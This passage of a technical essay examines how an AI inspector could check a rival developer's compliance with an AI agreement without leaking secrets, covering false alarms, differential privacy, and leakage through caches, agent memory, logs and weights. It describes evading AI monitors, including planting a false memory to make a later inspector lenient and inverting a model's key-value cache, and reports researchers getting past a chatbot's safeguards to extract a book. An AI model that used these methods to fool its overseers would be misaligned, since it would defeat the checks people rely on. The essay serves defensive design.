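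Deterrence can also leave a large risk if someone cheats anyway. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause the development of frontier AI. The payoffs are invented and in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly resumes and the other fails to notice in time, and 1.0 if the other notices and the race starts again. With a chance *q* of timely detection, cheating is no better than pausing if

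*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. But a country that cheated despite this would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for. Deterrence at 32% is therefore a reasonable goal only if the parties could survive a successful violation and both calculate this coolly.

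Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it leaks. Including leakage could shorten the agreement considerably. In the example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and will put no more than this into monitoring. Deterrence takes more resources as the pause goes on, because growing computing power would let a secret programme catch up faster, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If leaked secrets reduced each country's gain by a fixed 0.5, only 1.0 would remain for monitoring, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile just before the sixth month.

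### False alarms use up the budget

False alarms were already a problem when one verdict covered A's 20 clusters, and they become much worse with thousands of checks. If each check wrongly flags a good record 0.1% of the time, 3,000 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 95% of inspections of an honest developer. To keep that rate below 5%, each check can wrongly flag a good record no more than about once in 58,000 times.

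Guo and colleagues estimate that their test does better, with fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 requests, but they extrapolated this rate from tests on only a few thousand. Even at one in 100,000, an inspection that makes 3,000 checks has a 3% chance of raising a false alarm. Suppose the weekly inspection of A has this 3% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of catching a violation, and A breaks the rule in 1% of weeks. B will then receive roughly two accusations a year, and three out of four will be false. If B asks ten follow-up questions each time, A reveals up to 15 bits a year to clear itself of violations it did not commit.

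The inspector could instead accuse A only after several checks have failed. Guo and colleagues tolerate three flagged requests a day and reject the company at the fourth. Under this rule, an honest company would fail less than once in 10 million days. The daily chance of catching the cheat in their example drops from 95% to about 35%, but if the cheating continues, the chance of catching it within ten days is still about 99%. A fixed threshold suits widespread, lasting violations, but it would miss a single serious one.

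False alarms are even more disruptive when the first reported violation ends the session. If an inspector wrongly answered "not compliant" 10% of the time, roughly the rate at which the coding tool disputed Rowstron's audits, a session with an honest developer would last ten questions on average. Taking the majority of five independent readings would cut the error rate to about 1%, but an honest developer would still have a 58% chance of a false alarm within 100 questions.

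The agreement also has to specify what happens when the budget runs out. If inspections stop until the next year, A can provoke questions with minor breaches, wait until B has used its last one, and then commit a serious violation. B could keep some questions in reserve for the end of the year. A safer rule would exempt the weekly verdict from the cut-off and send any further accusation to human inspectors whom both sides approved beforehand.

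## Adding noise to verdicts with differential privacy

A query budget limits how many answers B receives. Another defence makes each answer partly random, so that B cannot trace it to any single record. Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack showed that small errors do not prevent this. *Differential privacy*, which grew out of that work, specifies how much randomness is needed.

The simplest method is *randomised response*. The inspector reaches a verdict, and ordinary code then releases the true verdict with probability

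exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε))

and the opposite verdict otherwise. Here exp(ε) is the number *e* ≈ 2.718 raised to the power ε. At ε = 1, B receives the true verdict 73% of the time. An accusation is then 2.7 times as likely if A broke the rule as if A complied. If B thought there was an even chance that A had cheated, an accusation raises its estimate to 73%. If B started at 1%, it ends up at only 2.7%.

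In general, a randomised method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(*M*(*D*′) in *S*) + δ

Neighbouring datasets differ in one protected unit, such as one record. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is the small amount, often around one in 100,000, by which a probability may exceed the limit set by ε. The guarantee that Richter and Kusner gave whistle-blowers is the special case with ε = 0.

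The values of ε add up over repeated answers. Two answers with ε = 1 can together multiply B's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. To keep a year of weekly verdicts within a total of 1, each verdict could have an ε of only 1/52, and randomised response would then give the true verdict 50.5% of the time. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives exactly how fast the total can grow if the parties accept a small δ. With a δ of one in a million, 100 answers with an ε of 0.1 each total at most about 4.8, rather than 10. But 100 answers with an ε of 3 or more each can still total almost the full sum, as Zhang (2026) calculates in *From One Query to Many*.

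### Choosing the protected unit

The parties have to decide what counts as one protected unit, because the noise has to be large enough to hide it. Suppose A's log contains 100,000 training episodes and the inspector releases a count of those that break the rule. The usual method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has tails that shrink exponentially. Its scale is the most that one unit can change the count, divided by ε. For ε = 0.1, this gives:

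| Protected unit | Most it can change the count | Scale of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One episode | 1 | 10 |
| One customer, with up to 20 episodes | 20 | 200 |
| Whether A uses technique X, which could affect every episode | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the noise is ten times larger than the log, so the count is useless. Many of A's most valuable secrets belong in that row, because a training method or a research direction can affect almost everything the inspector reads. Noise is better at protecting individual customers or episodes.

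Stating only a value of ε can therefore mislead readers. Zhang compared five systems that let a language model answer questions from private documents, and the guarantee in all five applies to single documents. If a patient has 20 records, each protected with an ε of 10, the general guarantee for the patient is an ε of 200, which is no protection. Zhang recommends that anyone stating an ε also name the protected unit, the number of questions covered and everything the observer can see.

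### Why noise cannot hide a violation and reveal it

Suppose the protected unit is one training run and A has secretly carried out a single forbidden run. Let *D* be A's records with that run, *D*′ the same records without it, and *S* the set of outputs that would lead B to accuse A. The probability of an accusation given *D* is the true-positive rate, and the probability given *D*′ is the false-positive rate. The definition then says

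true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an inspection with a false alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 2.7% of such violations. This limit applies no matter what B does with the output. Kairouz and colleagues show that this limit and a matching one on missed violations are together equivalent to differential privacy.

| ε | Most violations caught, with 1% false alarms | How sure B can become about any one run, starting from 50% |
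|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

At ε = 5, B can catch the forbidden run reliably, but B could then become equally sure about every other run without violating the guarantee. If the violation is itself the protected unit, no choice of ε avoids this problem, and the parties have to give up either the protection or the check.

### Violations that touch many records

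Noise works well when a violation is much larger than the protected unit. Suppose A trained on visible reasoning in 1,000 of its 100,000 episodes, and the protected unit is one episode. The inspector judges each episode separately, then ordinary code counts the violations, adds noise of scale 10 and releases "not compliant" if the result exceeds 500.

The chance that Laplace noise of scale *b* exceeds a positive number *t* is ½ exp(−*t*/*b*). An honest developer with a count of zero fails only if the noise exceeds 500, which happens about once in 10²² inspections. The chance of missing the 1,000 violations is the same. Because ε is only 0.1 for each episode, if B was undecided about a particular episode, it could become at most 52% sure.

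The detection limit still applies, but it no longer restricts B here, because the relevant ε is multiplied by the number of episodes the violation touches, *m*, which brings it to 100. For a violation that touches only ten episodes, ε is 1, so B can again catch at most 2.7% of cases with 1% false alarms.

If the threshold were 500, a developer could break the rule in 400 episodes with about a 1 in 44,000 chance of getting caught. If noise were the only source of error, the parties could lower the threshold to 100. An honest developer with a count of zero would then face that same small chance of a false alarm, and the check would catch 99.7% of violations that affect 150 episodes. The inspector's mistakes are a bigger obstacle to lowering the threshold. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of episodes, an honest developer would have a count of about 100 before noise is added, so the threshold has to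 be well above that.

Those mistakes can also reveal secrets that noise does not hide. Suppose technique X confuses the inspector, so that the inspector wrongly flags 200 episodes if A uses X and 100 if A does not. Publishing the count with noise of scale 10 would reveal whether A uses X. If the system releases only the verdict, B sees "compliant" in both cases, because both counts are far below 500. The noise still protects the individual episodes.

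The guarantee depends on the inspector judging each episode in a fresh session. If one model read the whole log at once, a single planted sentence could change its judgment of every episode, and noise of scale 10 would be far too small. With separate sessions, changing one episode changes the count by at most 1, even if someone has rigged the model.

### Paying only for answers above a threshold

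B may want many such counts. If A and B agree on 1,000 of them with a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of only 0.001, which requires noise of scale 1,000. A true count of zero would then fail a threshold of 100 in 45% of checks.

The *sparse vector technique* avoids most of this cost when few answers are positive. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give a version that works as follows for counts that one record can change by at most 1:

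1. Add noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold, once.
2. For each question, add fresh noise of scale 4*c*/ε to the count, where *c* is the number of positive answers allowed.
3. Release only "above" or "below".
4. Stop after *c* answers of "above".

The scale of the noise does not depend on the number of questions. With ε = 1 and *c* = 1, the two noise scales are 2 and 4. If all 1,000 true counts are zero and the threshold is 100, the chance of any false alarm is about 1 in 100 million.

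Answers of "below" use no extra privacy budget because they all share the same noisy threshold. Adding one record to A's log can raise every count by at most 1. If the threshold also rose by 1, a long run of "below" answers would be at least as likely as before. Because of the noise, B can learn only a little about whether the threshold is 1 higher. That small leak counts against the budget once, however long the run is. This argument fails for an "above" answer, which must use up part of the budget. The stop-at-first-violation rule for query budgets has the same structure, but its budget is measured in bits instead of ε.

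The technique is easy to get wrong. Of the six versions that Lyu and colleagues compared, only two met their claimed guarantee. Some of the others never stopped answering, added no noise to the counts, or released the noisy count itself. One version's true ε could be about 75 times the claimed value when it allowed 50 positive answers. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof for a version in which the questions do not depend on earlier answers. That version would suit an agreed question set.

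### Confirming results on hidden data

Dwork and colleagues designed both SparseValidate and Thresholdout for analysts who keep testing ideas on the same hidden data, or holdout set. Thresholdout uses the sparse vector technique. An analyst measures something on an open dataset, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout compares the figure with the same measurement on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the open figure, which the analyst already had. Otherwise, it returns the hidden figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget.

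The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden dataset, as long as few of them reveal a discrepancy. An inspection could work similarly. A would declare figures about its training, and the inspector would confirm each one unless it didn't match A's records. An honest developer would use little of the privacy budget.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions and receive scores on hidden labels. The method releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It rounds scores instead of adding noise, and the proof counts the different sequences of scores a team could receive. By that count, 1,000 submissions with a margin of 0.01 can reveal at most about 1,900 bits. If every submission received a score with five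 decimal places, as on the competition site Kaggle at the time, the limit would be about 16,600 bits.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attacker who submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's method soon greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy, while the Ladder's error stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method.

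Colluding participants weaken the Ladder, just as rivals who pool their answers weaken a query budget. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The Ladder is also designed to keep scores accurate, not to keep the hidden data secret. It does not satisfy differential privacy because it adds no noise, so a single record can determine whether a score clears the margin.

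### Measured leakage from a model's context

The tests most similar to an AI inspector involve language models that read private examples in their prompt. A common defence splits the examples into groups, runs the model separately on each group, and adds noise when it combines the results. Each example can then affect only one group's output.

In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how much such systems leak. They inserted a distinctive string or false statement into the private examples half the time, then asked a question designed to reveal whether it was there. They calculated a measured ε of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), where *a* is the share of correct guesses. Xia, Liu and Xiong (2026) later used a stronger test in *SnapAudit*. They saved the model's outputs before any noise was added, then simulated the noise 400,000 times.

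| Guaranteed ε | Measured by Choi and colleagues, eight combinations of model and task | Measured by Xia and colleagues, noisy voting on news topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 to 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.51 to 0.69 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.85 to 1.16 | 3.93 |
| 8 | 1.34 to 2.04 | 7.88 |

In the first set of results, the measured leakage was far below the guaranteed limit, but a better attack almost reached that limit. A should therefore plan for the full ε rather than the leakage that today's attackers can measure.

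Xia and colleagues also found systems that leaked more than their guarantee allowed. In one, a standard formula added too little noise at large values of ε, so the true ε was at least 17.3 instead of the guaranteed 16. In another, the designers underestimated how much one example could change the output in a special case, so the true ε was about 1.5 instead of the guaranteed 1.

Defences without calibrated noise did worse. Choi and colleagues told the model not to reveal its examples and had GPT-5 screen the answers. The screening stopped a crude request to print everything, but their own attack still worked perfectly because it needed only a change in the answer, not a copy of the private text. Adding noise did make the answers less useful. Sorting tasks kept most of the benefit of the private examples at ε = 1, but written answers remained well below the quality of answers without noise,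 which is another reason to prefer short verdicts to reports.

These tests covered single questions. In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied systems that answer hundreds of questions from private documents. Adding up the privacy loss from every answer could require a total ε of about 1,000 for useful results. They instead gave each document its own privacy budget and withdrew the document once that budget was used up. Because most documents were relevant to only one or two questions, the total ε fell to about 10.

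This saving could be dangerous in an inspection, because B will keep asking about the same suspicious files. Those files would run out of privacy budget first, and the inspector would then have to ignore them. According to Zhang, the settings that Wu and colleagues report allow each document to count towards only one answer.

Zhang describes another option, in which the owner uses private documents to generate an artificial collection with noise built in. B could then ask unlimited questions about it without further loss of privacy. But the collection would have to hide anything found in only one record, including a lone violation.

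Zhang also shows that no value of ε can cover an inspector that quotes A's files. If a file does not exist, the chance of an identifiable quotation from it is zero, so the definition allows the quotation with probability at most δ when the file does exist.

### Bits or ε

Dwork and colleagues point out that neither a limit on bits nor differential privacy implies the other. A one-bit answer to "Does the log contain episode 17?" satisfies a strict bit limit but reveals whether the episode is there. Conversely, a long report can satisfy differential privacy if no single record affects it much.

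| | Limit in bits | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How much B can learn about any secret | How much B can learn about one protected unit |
| When it gives no useful protection | The secret is no longer than the limit | The secret affects many units, or the total ε is large |
| What A has to trust | The filter on the answers | The code that adds the noise and separates the records |
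| Effect on true verdicts | None | Some become wrong |

Dwork and colleagues also measure both kinds of limit by the largest factor by which an answer can raise the probability of any particular dataset, expressed in bits. For *n* records, an ε-differentially private answer has a limit of 1.44 × ε × *n* bits. With 100,000 episodes and ε = 0.1, the limit is 14,400 bits, which is too high to usefully protect a ten-bit secret about A's research. The noisy check with the threshold of 500 satisfies both kinds of limit, since its verdict can carry at most 1 bit and has an ε of 0.1 for each episode.

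### Accusations that depend on chance

A and B may refuse a system that makes random accusations. This objection rules out randomised response at ε = 1, which would accuse an honest developer about 14 times a year. It would also let a developer who cheated blame any accusation on the noise.

The usual way to reduce false accusations is to confirm an accusation before acting on it. Suppose B accuses A only after three "not compliant" results in a row, each with fresh noise. The chance of a false accusation falls from 27% to 1.9%, but the chance of catching a real violation also falls, from 73% to 39%. The total ε can reach 3, and 39% is exactly the highest detection rate that this ε allows at a 1.9% false accusation rate. Confirmation therefore does not get around the detection limit when the violation is the protected unit.

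Confirmation works much better with noisy counts because chance matters only near the threshold. If A has 470 flagged episodes and the threshold is 500, noise of scale 10 produces a false alarm 2.5% of the time. A second count with fresh noise cuts this to 0.06%. With 530 flagged episodes, A would still fail both counts 95% of the time. The second count raises the total ε from 0.1 to 0.2. If a violation touches 1,000 episodes, A could not plausibly blame the result on noise, since the probability of that is 1 in 10²².

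The parties could also agree to follow every positive result with an exact recount. An honest developer far below the threshold would almost never face one, and nobody would be accused by chance alone. But if the true count were 501, removing one episode would change the final verdict. The privacy guarantee for that episode would then fail, although the verdict would still reveal at most 1 bit.

Neither party should know the noise in advance or see it afterwards. If A knew that the next draw was strongly negative, it could break the rule in more episodes without getting caught. If B knew the noise, it could subtract it from any published count to get the true count. Each party could send an encrypted random number to the trusted execution environment, which would combine the two numbers to generate the noise and then delete them.

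## What the inspector keeps after the inspection

Fixed answers, budgets and noise limit what B receives, but the inspector must still read A's files to reach a verdict. Copies of what it read can remain after the session in the model's working context, in logs, in the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions, and in the model's weights. Anyone who later obtains a copy can learn A's secrets from it without using the verdicts.

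### The working context and its cache

A language model can work only with text in its *context*, so every file the inspector opens goes there. As it reads, the model also saves some intermediate results for each token to avoid computing them again. This *key-value cache* is just a long list of numbers, but someone who has it and a copy of the model can turn it back into text. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, describe how:

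1. Run the copy of the model on the text recovered so far and list the most probable next tokens.
2. Compute the cache entry that each of these tokens would produce, and compare it with the real entry.
3. When one token's entry is far closer than the others, add that token to the text and move on to the next position.

The attacker can confirm one small piece at a time, as in Vaudenay's padding attack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token file takes at most 100 million trials, and usually far fewer because the model's predictions rank the right token near the top. If the inspector runs an open model, B already has the copy it needs.

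Erasing the cache means overwriting it everywhere it was stored. According to Luo and colleagues, services almost always keep it unencrypted, and fast ones deliberately move it out of the protected hardware into ordinary memory or storage. Their defence scrambles the entries with secret matrices and usually adds less than 1% to the response time. An inspector that handles one case at a time could instead keep its cache inside the protected hardware.

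The software around the model makes further copies of the prompt. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put random markers into prompts for models running on their own computers and found the prompts in the program's memory after the model had answered. Overwriting that memory removed many copies but not all. Some applications also saved prompts to disk unencrypted. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, one logged-in user could load another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials.

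Graphics processors, which do most of the computing for large models, add further difficulties. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues reported that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors did not keep data in the processor's own memory confidential or ensure that nothing remained between jobs, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) does not cover the security of links between processors, although the largest models need many processors working together. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z considers protection on graphics processors less mature than on ordinary ones, but improving. She also regards extracting keys by tapping a chip's memory connection as fairly easy for a state that physically holds the machine.

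### Logs and a court order

Most software logs requests and errors so that its operators can find faults. An inspector's log could contain passages from A's code, and anyone with access to the log could read them directly. To erase it, the operator has to find every copy, including backups. Encrypting the log from the start makes this easier, because destroying the key then makes all the copies unreadable.

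A court can order a company to keep logs it promised to delete. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted conversations within 30 days. The order overrode that policy for ordinary users and many business customers, but it did not affect customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI did not store their conversations. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025, though OpenAI still held those it had already preserved.

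A should therefore prefer an inspector that never writes a readable log over an operator that promises to delete one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that data owners be able to check that a system does not save, copy or log their data in a way that allows later access. For this check, A has to read the program's code as well as verify the signed measurement from a trusted execution environment because, as Gloria Z points out, the measured program could keep everything.

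### Notes that survive a "forget" command

Many AI agents keep a long-term memory, a store of notes or past conversations that they search in later sessions. An inspector could use such a memory to recall last week's findings and read only the files that have changed. The memory would then contain A's secrets, often in several forms, because memory systems summarize and reorganize what they store.

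In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in old conversations and tried to get agents to repeat them. When the memory held summaries of key facts, the agents revealed about 20% of the codes before any deletion. Deleting only the original conversation made no measurable difference, because the summaries still contained the codes. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text, deleted the summaries, or blacked out the codes in every copy. The deletion tests covered only 50 conversation histories.

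*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a control group. One agent received a secret code, stored a summary and then deleted the original record. A matching agent never received the code. A single direct question recovered the code from the first agent in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar material. It never recovered the code from the second agent. The summaries copied the original text word for word, so this result mainly confirms that deleting a record doesn't protect a secret if a copy remains.

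Another experiment removed the complete code but left its three parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. Three small models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the system deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the original record, but this required a complete list of which notes came from which records.

Saleh and colleagues also found that a badly designed test can report a successful deletion when there was none. In one set of 104 cases, the scoring software counted no recoveries from the model Mistral, although 77 of its replies contained the secret. The software was checking the wrong field for the answer.

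Random codes are easier to delete than most real secrets, which leave traces in other records. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, each with a trail of ordinary messages that never state the secret but together imply it. They then asked multiple-choice questions in two ways. In the first, the agent searched its own memory. In the second, the same model received all the surviving evidence directly. The table gives the results for a memory that stores every message unchanged, across four models:

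| What the system deleted | Secrets recovered through the agent's search | Secrets recovered from all surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% to 95% | 94% to 100% |
| The messages stating the secret | 57% to 60% | 96% to 99% |
| Those and ten more found by a search | 19% to 23% | 59% to 62% |
| Those and ten more chosen by the model | 8% to 11% | 41% to 46% |

After the most thorough deletion, the agent seemed to have forgotten roughly 90% of the secrets, but someone with the right messages could still work out more than 40% of them. Deleting five well-chosen evidence messages would have been enough for any one secret. The system missed the right ones because it searched for messages that resembled the request, and the evidence often didn't resemble it. If an inspector deleted its note that A's next large run had begun, notes about chip deliveries and electricity use could still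 reveal the run.

Long-term memory can also let a trick in one inspection affect the next. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which a document plants a false memory that changes an agent's behaviour in a later session. A could plant one to make next month's inspector more lenient. Rowstron's inspector has no long-term memory, partly for this reason. For rivals, starting each inspection with an empty memory is much safer than trying to delete the right notes, though the inspector then has to read everything again.

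### Secrets in the weights

A's files can also end up in a model's weights if the inspector's developer trains the next version on past inspections, perhaps to make it better at spotting violations. Anyone who can use that version could then try to make it repeat what it learned.

For *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. After getting around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% without any workaround, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4.0%. A famous book appears many times in training data, in full and in quotations, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a model would reproduce from a file it has seen once. The risk to A would be greater if the developer trained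 the model repeatedly on a small collection of inspections.

*Unlearning* methods adjust a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the information was gone. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the rest. The facts were independent, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers. Yet it regained 88% of its original accuracy, which means the information was still in the weights after unlearning.

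Even storing the weights less precisely can undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before their weights were rounded to four bits each, and 83% afterward. The methods in both studies had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

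The reliable remedy is to discard the model and either go back to a version from before it saw A's files or train a new one without them. Forbidding training on inspected data from the start is far easier. If the inspector's weights are frozen, A can compare their hash before and after each session to confirm they haven't changed. Someone could still train a different model on a copy of the files, so the other places need clearing too.

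### Records for appeals and later inspections

If the inspector erases everything, A cannot show that an accusation was a mistake, and B cannot have an old case checked again. Cankaya wants rivals to be able to recheck old evidence with newer software. A cheat would then have to fool future inspectors, which is much harder than fooling one whose model it can study today.

Some defences from earlier sections also require the system to record which questions it has already answered and how much of the query budget B has used. These records can consist of questions, verdicts and counts, without anything from A's files.

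A can keep the evidence itself, as long as it cannot alter it. Rowstron has both A and the inspector maintain a chain of hashes. If *q*ᵢ is the inspector's *i*th request for a file or search and *a*ᵢ is A's reply, then

*H*₀ = hash(fingerprint of all the files, session ticket)

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so if A later changed a single reply, every hash after it would change. Both sides sign the chain as it grows. A stores the full exchange in what Rowstron calls an evidence locker, and the inspector keeps nothing after the session ends.

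The hashes can leak secrets if B receives them, as it does in Cankaya's design. If a settings file has only 1,024 possible versions, B can hash each one and see which matches. A can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping that number with the evidence. A needs a new number each time, because otherwise B could see which files had changed since the last inspection.

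The main ways of keeping records differ in who can open them:

| Record | Who can read it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files held by A, with hashes held by B | A, and any later inspector to which A gives the files | Checking old evidence again | A can destroy the files |
| The inspector's reasoning, encrypted for A | A | Appeals by A | A can keep an embarrassing record closed |
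| Logs that only the agreed environment can decrypt | Programs that both parties have approved | Checking again without A's help | One break-in could expose years of secrets |

Hashed files that A keeps seem the best basis for an agreement between A and B, since no new copy of A's secrets leaves its control. The parties can treat missing files as a failed check, so A gains little by destroying them. But this rule needs an end date, or A would have to store its secrets forever. Two years, for example, would leave time for appeals and for better inspectors, and A could then delete the files. Until then, a court could order A to hand them over. Rowstron expects A to use its locker as evidence if a court demands it.

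### Proving that a machine is empty

A may not believe that the inspector's machine has erased its files, especially if B supplied the machine. In a *proof of secure erasure*, the machine must fill its entire memory with random-looking data and then respond to queries about that data. If it has kept anything else, some of the required data will be missing. Cankaya and the engineering firm Amodo Design propose this test mainly for checking the inspected party's AI hardware, but A could also use it on the inspector's machine.

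samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes Amodo's version:

1. The tester sends a short random seed.
2. The machine uses it to compute a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones, and writes them over all its memory.
3. The tester asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer.

The time limit stops the machine from keeping a secret in memory and recomputing the missing hashes on demand. In Amodo's example, a processor can compute about 40,900 hashes within the one-millisecond limit, but recomputing a missing value takes at least 65,536. The machine must fill all its memory at once, since it could otherwise move the secret from one part to another. It also must not have a fast connection to a second machine that could hold the secret.

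Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a group of AI servers takes tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives takes hours. Amodo's figures for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system are 43 minutes for the fast memory and possibly more than 24 hours with the drives included. Both are extrapolations from smaller tests. In one, a drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160 once its fast section was full. An inspector without drives would avoid most of this delay.

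The test works better for large secrets than for small ones. If the machine has kept 1% of its memory for stolen data, 300 random questions have a 95% chance of exposing it. But the two-kilobyte algorithm from our earlier example would take up only about 63 of the 4.4 billion locations in 130 gigabytes of memory, so the tester would need some 200 million questions for the same chance. samdorey also expects that up to a gigabyte, enough for half a million such algorithms, will be impossible to wipe because the machine needs some software to run the test.

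A proof of erasure can therefore reassure A that the machine no longer holds A's model weights, but not that it has erased a short secret such as a key or a research result. To protect short secrets, A could insist that the machine never leave its site and that both parties watch its memory chips being destroyed when the agreement ends.

### Outside models and encrypted audits

None of this helps if the inspector sends A's files to an outside company's model, as Rowstron's prototype does, because A cannot wipe that company's computers. Rowstron lets A supply its own account for the outside model, so that any confidentiality agreement A already has with the company applies. That may be enough for a commercial audit, but it would not be for an inspection between rival states or if the company competes with A. Even with such an agreement, a court could order the company to keep its logs. A model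 running entirely inside the agreed environment avoids the problem, though it may be somewhat less capable.

Another possibility is an audit in which the auditor never sees the data unencrypted. *Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, used it to check the actions of AI agents, such as sending an email, before the agents carry them out:

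1. The user's own software turns the proposed action and its background into a list of numbers and encrypts the list.
2. The auditor measures how similar the encrypted list is to encrypted examples of unsafe actions.
3. The user's software decrypts the similarity scores and blocks the action if the highest score is above a threshold.

The system reached an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1 on 1,252 actions. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Each encrypted comparison took about 0.18 seconds in a typical setup, and encryption did not change the decision in any of 760 tests. Even if the auditor kept everything it received, it could learn nothing about the content without the user's key.

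This division of work suits a user who wants an honest check, but A may not want one. In an inspection, A's software would choose the numbers and decrypt the result, so A could encrypt a harmless list and report a good score. B would need proof that the list came from A's real files and that A reported the true result. The calculation is also much simpler than reading code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet practical for running AI models at the necessary scale and speed. For now, homomorphic encryption could help an inspector compare A's files with known examples of violations, but an inspector that has to understand unfamiliar code still needs to read it unencrypted.
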